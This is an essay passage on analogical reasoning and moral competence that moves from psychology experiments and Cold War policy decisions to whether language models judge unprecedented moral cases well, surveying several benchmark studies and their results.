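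In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so he divides his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, the students studied this story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and a few minutes later tried to solve the medical puzzle. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help, 92 per cent found the solution, but only 20 per cent did without the hint.

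The groups were small, but later experiments found the same pattern. Most people can apply an old case once somebody points it out, but they often fail to notice that they know one. Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that students were about twice as likely to notice if they had compared two stories with the same solution, probably because the comparison drew attention to what the stories shared.

People often notice the wrong similarities between cases. Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus, in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), gave people a set of stories and, some days later, a second set. The new stories tended to remind them of old ones with similar characters and settings. But when the same people rated the pairs, they thought the better matches were those in which events happened for the same reasons, so they were better at recognising a good analogy than at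 thinking of one.

Expertise helps people judge unfamiliar cases. When Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked people to sort physics problems in 1981, beginners put all the problems about ramps together, while physicists grouped problems by the law they would use to solve them. Laura Novick found in 1988 that students who were good at mathematics were more likely to apply a solution from a problem that looked different, and quicker to abandon a solution from a problem that only looked similar.

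Ordinary people may also do better outside these experiments. In *How Analogies Are Generated* (2000), Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked participants to think of their own analogies for a government's plans to eliminate its deficit. Most of the analogies had little surface resemblance to public finance but shared some of the problem's structure. People may find it easier to draw on their own experience than to remember a story an experimenter has just given them. But the participants had been asked to argue a position, and thinking of an analogy for a position is different from finding the case that ought to decide the matter.

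### Korea in 1965

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) draws on declassified documents and interviews to examine how American officials used precedents in deciding, in 1965, to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. President Johnson and his advisers compared Vietnam with the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. They compared it above all with Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China had entered the war when those troops advanced too far north.

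Khong argues that people use such a comparison to judge what kind of situation they are in, what is at stake, what to do, how likely that is to succeed and whether it is morally right. On his account, Korea helps to explain both why the officials intervened and why, for fear of provoking China again, they chose limited, gradual measures.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, tested the comparison between Vietnam and Korea. He pointed out that South Korea had a fairly stable government, that the United States had the backing of the United Nations there, and that the war began with an open invasion. South Vietnam's government kept changing, and much of the fighting was an insurgency inside the country. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam was a better guide. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war. This was a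 real difference, but it did not show that Korea was a good match.

Khong thinks policymakers tend to pick analogies that superficially resemble the present case and then hold on to them despite contrary evidence. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been responsible for East Asia at the State Department when the Korean War began, so it is unsurprising that he thought of Korea.

Khong argues that the comparison with Korea influenced the officials' decision to fight and wasn't just a justification for a choice they had already made for other reasons. He says that they made the comparison in private as well as in public, and that it explains why they preferred some military options to others. This makes it likely that Korea had some influence, but nobody can test what the officials would have decided in 1965 without it. Khong also studied a war that went badly, and comparisons may work better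 in decisions that turn out well.

In October 1962, American officials considered bombing Soviet missile sites in Cuba without warning. Robert Kennedy and George Ball objected that this would be like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison silly, partly because the United States had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The comparison may have helped by making his advisers ask whether they could justify a surprise attack, even if Acheson was right that the two cases differed.

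### From puzzles to moral questions

This evidence suggests that people can judge new cases by means other than precedent. When they use precedents, they seem to go wrong most often in noticing the relevant case and in testing the first one that comes to mind. They usually find it easier to apply a case that somebody else has pointed out.

There is less evidence on moral questions. Gick and Holyoak's puzzle had a solution, so they could count how many students solved it. If a woman fails to connect her own decision with a similar one she made last year, an experimenter can't easily say what she should have concluded from the earlier one. Something like the hint also occurs in everyday life. Jan Baalsrud's hostess knew that other families might have to shelter her own son, but Marius had to bring it up. Such examples show that people sometimes miss these connections, but they don't show how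 often this happens.

Expertise may also help less in moral judgement than in physics. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of similar moral dilemmas. The order of the two cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's. The first case seems to have worked as a precedent for the second simply because it came first. Philosophers may never find out that they judged a dilemma badly, whereas physicists who group problems badly will find out when they get wrong answers.

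Chen and Zhang's experiment with Reddit comments suggests that people have difficulty using past cases, as well as noticing them. Software had already found the past cases for the participants, but most still did not make full use of them when they gave their own verdicts.

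## Whether failing at an unprecedented case shows a lack of moral competence

Suppose a nurse has judged ordinary cases well for twenty years and then gets an entirely new one badly wrong. Her colleagues may blame bad luck or missing information. They may also wonder whether she ever understood why her earlier decisions were right, or had only learned which ones the hospital approves of. People have the same doubt about language models, which often give sensible moral advice but were trained on an enormous amount of moral advice written by people.

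### Performance and competence

A boy who breaks his sister's kite and says sorry because his father is watching has performed well. He shows moral competence only if he apologises because he has upset her. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities applied this distinction to language models in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means basing them on morally relevant considerations. Haas's co-author Joshua May, a philosopher at the university, doubts that any current system is morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

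Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction between competence and performance to Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows English, so linguists can use the distinction to excuse mistakes. Writers on AI mostly use it to argue that a system can perform well without being competent. The argument from failure goes further, taking certain mistakes as evidence that competence is lacking.

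1. Moral competence is responsiveness to moral considerations, rather than an ability to reproduce past verdicts.
2. Someone with either ability can get familiar cases right, but unprecedented cases tell the two apart.
3. This person or machine fails at unprecedented cases.
4. So this person or machine lacks moral competence.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because competent people make mistakes too, but a failure can still be evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that competent judges get 30 in 100 hard new cases wrong, and that people who only reproduce verdicts get 60 in 100 wrong. If a woman was equally likely to be either, and then fails at one such case,

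odds that she is competent = (1 / 1) × (0.30 / 0.60) = 1 / 2.

The probability that she is competent has fallen from a half to a third. A second, unrelated failure would reduce it to a fifth. In a familiar case, such as whether a nurse may sell a patient's records, competent and incompetent judges would both nearly always have been right, so her answer would have been almost no evidence either way.

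If a new case is so hard that competent judges get it wrong as often as everyone else, failing at it is not evidence that someone lacks moral competence. Repeated failures may also be weaker evidence than they appear, since a machine that gives the same bad answer to ten versions of one case may have made a single mistake.

### Why past verdicts are not enough

The best-known defence of the first premise is probably in the philosopher John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He thinks a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, and that nobody can codify what she knows. However carefully she wrote it down as rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

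For example, a man might resolve to visit his friends when they are in hospital. He soon adds "unless they ask me not to". Then a friend asks him not to come, plainly out of politeness, and he goes anyway. Another friend uses the same words and means them. He can usually tell when a friend means it, but he would struggle to write a rule for doing so.

McDowell draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of a pupil who is learning to add two. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, but after 1,000 he writes 1,004 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit more than one way of continuing, and he could also misapply any further rule he is given. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people are wrong to imagine that a kind of inner machinery guarantees the next step.

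Moral knowledge may be codifiable in principle. If Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith are right that wrong acts form a pattern, a long enough rulebook might capture that pattern. But nobody has that rulebook, so a person who knows only rules and past verdicts will still face cases that neither covers.

Anthropic gives a practical version of this reason in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company grants that rules are more predictable and transparent, and harder for a manipulative user to get around. But situations often arise that the rules were not written for, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgement, which can adapt to new situations, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a related reason, arguing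 that AI agents will face so many different situations that nobody could write and enforce a list of rules for them all. These are reasons to want a machine with good judgement, but they don't show whether Claude or any other model has it.

A defender of the nurse may accept the first premise but reply that competence can be limited to one domain. The nurse may be wise about dying patients and have poor judgement about business partners, and few people would say that she therefore lacks moral competence altogether. McDowell would partly disagree, because he thinks the virtues depend on one another. On his view, a nurse who lets one patient jump the queue out of kindness, without thinking of the others, has not fully understood what kindness requires.

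The reply works well when the new case comes from an unfamiliar part of life, but less well when it arises on the nurse's own ward, perhaps with a new drug. A domain has to include some cases that nobody has judged yet. If she can judge only the cases on her ward that somebody has already judged, her "domain" is just the set of past verdicts, and she has only the ability that the first premise contrasts with competence.

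### Training data as precedent

Defenders of language models can also object that "reproducing past verdicts" describes the models too crudely. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares training data with precedent. A judge looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to the case before her. A model picks up statistical patterns from a mass of text during training and extends them when it replies to a new prompt. Its replies, like the judge's decisions, are limited by past material but don't simply copy it.

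Caputo then turns to cases where several extensions fit the past equally well. A judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. A model's developers try to instil principles such as fairness and helpfulness through further training. Without this training, the model would tend to give the most probable reply given the data, even if that reply were a recipe for anthrax.

The comparison is useful, but training data differ from precedents in at least two ways. First, a court's decision comes from somebody with the authority to make it, usually with reasons. Training data include remarks by people who were joking, lying or badly mistaken, and no court has ruled on which to follow. Lazar finds it puzzling that models learn good moral reasoning from data that contain so much bad reasoning. Second, a judge who cites the decision she relied on can usually be held to it in the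 next case. A model can name a precedent when asked, but this doesn't show that the precedent influenced its answer.

The comparison helps clarify the first premise. A child also extends a pattern when she condemns something new, so doing the same doesn't by itself show that a model lacks moral competence. That depends on whether the pattern consists of features that bear on the verdict, which is hard to find out. Freire and colleagues report that Haas and her co-authors call this the "facsimile problem": a good answer may come from reasoning about the moral problem or from patterns in the training data that resemble such reasoning.

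### When nobody knows the right answer

The second premise assumes that an unprecedented case has a right answer. In 1996, the UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court was more hesitant in that opinion than in 2025, when it extended an old duty to the climate.

The Court first considered whether existing bans on poisoned weapons covered nuclear ones, since radiation also poisons people. It decided they did not, because states had understood those treaties to concern weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It then turned to the general principles that armies must not target civilians or cause unnecessary suffering. These principles also apply to weapons invented after states accepted them. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but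 said it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote decided it.

Three of the dissenting judges thought that using nuclear weapons could never be lawful. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected to the failure to decide. In her view, it is a judge's job to choose between conflicting norms.

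The Court said it stopped where it did because of the state of the law and the limited facts before it. Some governments had argued that small nuclear weapons could be used lawfully, but they had not said exactly when, or shown that using them would not lead to a larger exchange. So the legal question may have had an answer that the Court lacked the information to find, or it may have had no answer. Even if it had none, the moral question might still have one.

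Moral questions can probably lack a single right answer too. Sartre's student had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and it is hard to believe that either choice would have shown incompetence. If there are such cases, a verdict on one of them cannot count as a failure, but the way someone reaches it can. A general who thought about the extreme case and never considered the civilians would have failed, whatever he decided. The second premise is therefore better stated as a claim about reasons. Even when an unprecedented case has no single right verdict, it helps to show which considerations a person or a machine responds to.

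Familiar cases can also show a lack of moral competence if researchers change them slightly. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and her co-authors want researchers to vary many details of each question, some relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A system whose answer changes with the day is responding to an irrelevant detail, even though the case is familiar.

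### Three ways to fail

Suppose an old man talks every evening to a speaker that imitates his dead wife's voice. For two years it has stored what he tells it about his day. One night the speaker keeps repeating itself, so his carer, Nadia, resets it. The reset keeps the voice but erases everything the speaker had stored, and the man is heartbroken.

Nadia may not have known that a reset deletes the conversations. Then she lacked a fact about the machine that moral competence alone would not have given her, though a careful person might have checked. Or she may have known but not realised that he would mind, because she saw the conversations as just data. Then she failed to notice a moral feature of the situation. Or she may have realised that he would mind and decided that a quiet night mattered more. In that case she seems to have weighed the two badly, although some people would side with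 her if the noise had been keeping the whole building awake.

Only the last two count directly against Nadia's moral competence. New devices make ignorance and failure to notice more likely, because people don't yet know how the devices work or what they mean to their owners. All three end the same way for the old man, so anyone who looks only at what Nadia did cannot tell which happened.

Nadia could also have unplugged the speaker and asked him in the morning. This should count as a success, even though she would not have decided whether to reset it. She would have noticed that she didn't know what the stored conversations meant to him, and chosen an act she could undo. Recognising that past cases don't settle a new one takes some of the same sensitivity as judging it.

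Asking or waiting can also be a failure. A carer who has to ask whether she may take the old man's watch shows little moral understanding, and a doctor who waits for advice while a patient bleeds has made a bad choice. A reasonable test is whether a careful, well-informed person would also have been unsure, and whether the delay would have done less harm than a likely mistake. By this test Higgins had a point against her colleagues, since governments had come to the Court because they were unsure. But the Court was only giving advice, and a false show of certainty might have been worse than admitting doubt.

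The same test applies to a robot childminder that asks Jack and Jo about an early start. It is doing well if it asks only about cases their earlier decisions leave open, but if it asks about everything, they have little reason to have it put Emma to bed. Lazar argues more generally that constant human review of AI agents would sacrifice the benefits people build them for.

### Tests of language models

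In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to teach a machine moral judgement. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people, and it gave brief verdicts on whatever users typed in. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues argue that such systems model common intuitions without showing any deeper competence. They compare them to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic.

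Most later tests also looked at verdicts, so in the argument's terms they measured performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most checked whether a model agreed with human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios.

Haas and her co-authors propose a harder test. A man cannot father a child, so his own father donates sperm for the man's wife. The man would bring the child up as its father, although genetically he would be its half-brother. Nobody would have sex or conceive a child with a blood relative, though the arrangement sounds like incest. There may be other concerns, such as how the child would understand its family, or whether the man's father felt free to refuse. If a model objects that the arrangement is incestuous, it has probably matched the case to a familiar taboo because of a superficial resemblance. We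 could learn little from the verdict alone, because a model could disapprove for good or bad reasons.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports on eight models' answers to 986 questions about reproductive ethics. In one question, an infertile couple want to use sperm from the wife's brother. If they used her own egg, the child's genetic parents would be brother and sister. One of the models with the best overall results approved of the plan and encouraged it. The researchers also ranked procedures from least to most controversial, ending with the fusion of a horse egg and human sperm. They expected anyone who prohibited one procedure to prohibit the more controversial ones too, but some answers did not follow this pattern. The researchers blame the models' lack of lived experience and moral feeling, but their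 results don't test that explanation. The model that approved the couple's plan may have failed to connect "the wife's brother" with the source of the egg, which would be more like missing a fact than lacking moral feeling.

Kilov and colleagues tried to test directly whether models pick out what matters in a case. They asked six models and some members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to twelve cases from published research. In the second, 586 people compared answers to twelve unpublished cases, which mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones and had fewer moral hints in their wording.

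The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each model, with the human answers at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

The table converts their coefficients for the first task, identifying relevant features, into these chances. A dash means the difference from the human answers was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
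|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models beat the human answers on the published cases, and three did worse than the human answers on the new ones. The differences are modest, since even Claude's answer would win about two comparisons in five.

The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers used only the best of several responses to each case. This makes the models' worse result on the second set of cases less damning and their better result on the first more impressive. The cause of the change in results is also unclear. The second set was unpublished, contained distracting details and used less loaded language. Most of its assessors lived in Britain, while most of the first set's assessors lived in North America. The distracting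 details may have hurt the models' performance, or the models may have done well the first time because they had already been trained on the published cases. All six models are several generations old as of October 2026.

When asked what further information would help, four of the six models gave better answers than humans in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in the second. This bears on whether a machine can recognise the limits of what it knows. However, the question itself indicated that something might be missing, and Nadia had difficulty because nobody asked her such a question.

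### A dispute about checklists

Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tested reasoning on a larger scale. They collected 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked with love. For these dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then checked which criteria an answer met. The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Qwen3. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models' moral reasoning was lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it would do.

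This method suits cases without a single right answer. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same thirty dilemmas, the scores for the two sets, 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, did not differ significantly. Even these arguments missed many of the criteria, so a model that misses some may still be reasoning well.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar argue that the original comparison was unfair because the experts had written checklists while the models had written ordinary answers. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the experts' checklists the models' checklists captured.

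| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Score for a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models also listed at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations missing from the experts' checklists as the experts listed that were missing from the models'. Zhu and Lazar found that about 44 per cent of the experts' checklists broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

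This is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models know, but weaker evidence of competence. The four small models scored about as well as the large ones on checklists, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the small models' ordinary answers were much worse. The checklist task therefore probably measures the ability to list considerations rather than to see which of them matter. A student who writes down everything she remembers about medical ethics will also mention whatever the examiner had in mind. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that moral reasoning is more than listing considerations, and that organising them into an answer is a different task. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio of extra considerations, at 4.44, but it was one of the judges in that comparison.

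### Noticing what matters in a noisy case

In July 2026, some of the researchers who had found models deficient a year earlier published a more optimistic study. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, created 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They asked again after adding short emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. A model that can identify the morally relevant features should give much the same list both times.

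The researchers scored how close the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. For comparison, they also scored a model's lists for unrelated cases against each other, and these scores averaged between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. With the distractions, average scores ranged from 0.80 for Nemotron 3 Super to 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemma 4 31B also in that range. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the comparison level in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

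An average similarity score might miss a serious change in the features a model lists. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case. After a distraction, nine still match at 0.88, but the tenth, that the patient never consented, disappears, and its closest remaining match scores only 0.65. The average is still about 0.86. The number of features that models listed did often change, and the researchers admit that their measure may be too coarse to register every moral shift. Stable lists are necessary for moral sensitivity but do not prove it because, as the researchers also point out, a model could pass by giving the same vague list for every case.

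Noticing a feature is also different from weighing it. Zhu and Lazar mention a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional passages shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues used some of the same passages and found that the models' lists of features stayed much the same. The studies measured different things and may have tested different models, but both results could be right. Like Nadia in the third version of her story, a model might identify what matters and still give a verdict influenced by something else.

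None of these studies tests models on cases that are unprecedented in the relevant sense. The twelve cases from 2025 were unpublished but described everyday problems between people. *MoReBench* draws many of its dilemmas from earlier collections and from the ethics literature. GPT-5.4 wrote the 1,000 cases from 2026 using themes based on a standard list of moral concerns, and the researchers preferred the clearest examples of each theme. The wording and sometimes the combination of themes were new, but the moral considerations were familiar.

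The sperm donation case comes closest to being unprecedented, but doctors have discussed donation within families for years, and later models can learn the expected answer now that *Nature* has published the example. A researcher could fairly easily test whether a model notices changed background conditions, by describing a woman watering her garden and mentioning an empty reservoir among details about her roses and her hose. It would be harder to test a model on a consideration nobody has thought of, because the researcher would have to think of it first.

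Lazar is an author of four of the studies, including both optimistic ones, so independent researchers should check the results. The studies also test what Lazar calls analytical competence, which is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, not the disposition to act on them. A man can explain why he should visit his mother and still never go. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that different benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions. Under the strong definition that Freire and colleagues discuss, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack moral competence however well they answer.

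### People fail too

People also do badly at unfamiliar cases. They overlook precedents they know, and their verdicts can change with the order in which they see two dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues found that professional philosophers did no better than the other human respondents on any of the five tasks. If failing at such cases shows a lack of moral competence, then most people lack it, so anyone who considers most people competent should accept that a machine that fails about as often could be competent too. Lazar thinks current systems are probably already better at moral reasoning than the median human.

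This parity argument is right that people and machines should meet the same standard: they should respond to the considerations that matter, ignore those that don't, and recognise when a case is beyond their competence. But the same answer can be better evidence of competence in a person than in a machine. A teenager who says something sensible about a runaway trolley has probably worked some of it out herself, whereas a model has processed the puzzle along with decades of commentary on it. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and her co-authors also describe models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. People are sensitive to wording too, but if someone reversed herself like this, her friends would doubt that she had a view at all.

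Critics of the parity argument often reply that people are accountable. Nadia can apologise, explain herself and lose her job, while nobody can blame the speaker. This difference is important, but it concerns responsibility more than competence. A trainee doctor may judge a case well even though her consultant answers for the decision. When a model fails, the people who built it may be the right ones to answer for it. *Governing AI through character* points out that Anthropic's judgements are often present in its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds before any user talks to Claude.

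Another reply is that people learn from their mistakes. After seeing one client heartbroken, Nadia will probably never reset another speaker without asking. A model that made the same mistake may repeat it with the next customer unless its developers retrain it or give it a record of what happened. This reply bears more directly on competence, because someone who sees the harm she did and never changes is hardly responding to it. But people learn from a mistake only if they find out about it, and many, like the Sunday driver, never do.

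The scale at which an adviser is used also matters. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same new question, and each has its own adviser with a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If the advisers err independently, about 50 hospitals will go wrong, and the other 950 may notice. If every hospital instead relies on one system that has the same chance of error and gives them all the same answer, usually none will go wrong, but one time in twenty all 1,000 will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the second arrangement is more dangerous because no hospital is left to disagree, although the system's developers could also correct the error everywhere at once.

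This doesn't make the system less competent than an adviser with the same error rate, but it does mean hospitals should demand better evidence before they all rely on it, just as they would if one doctor were about to decide for every patient in the country.
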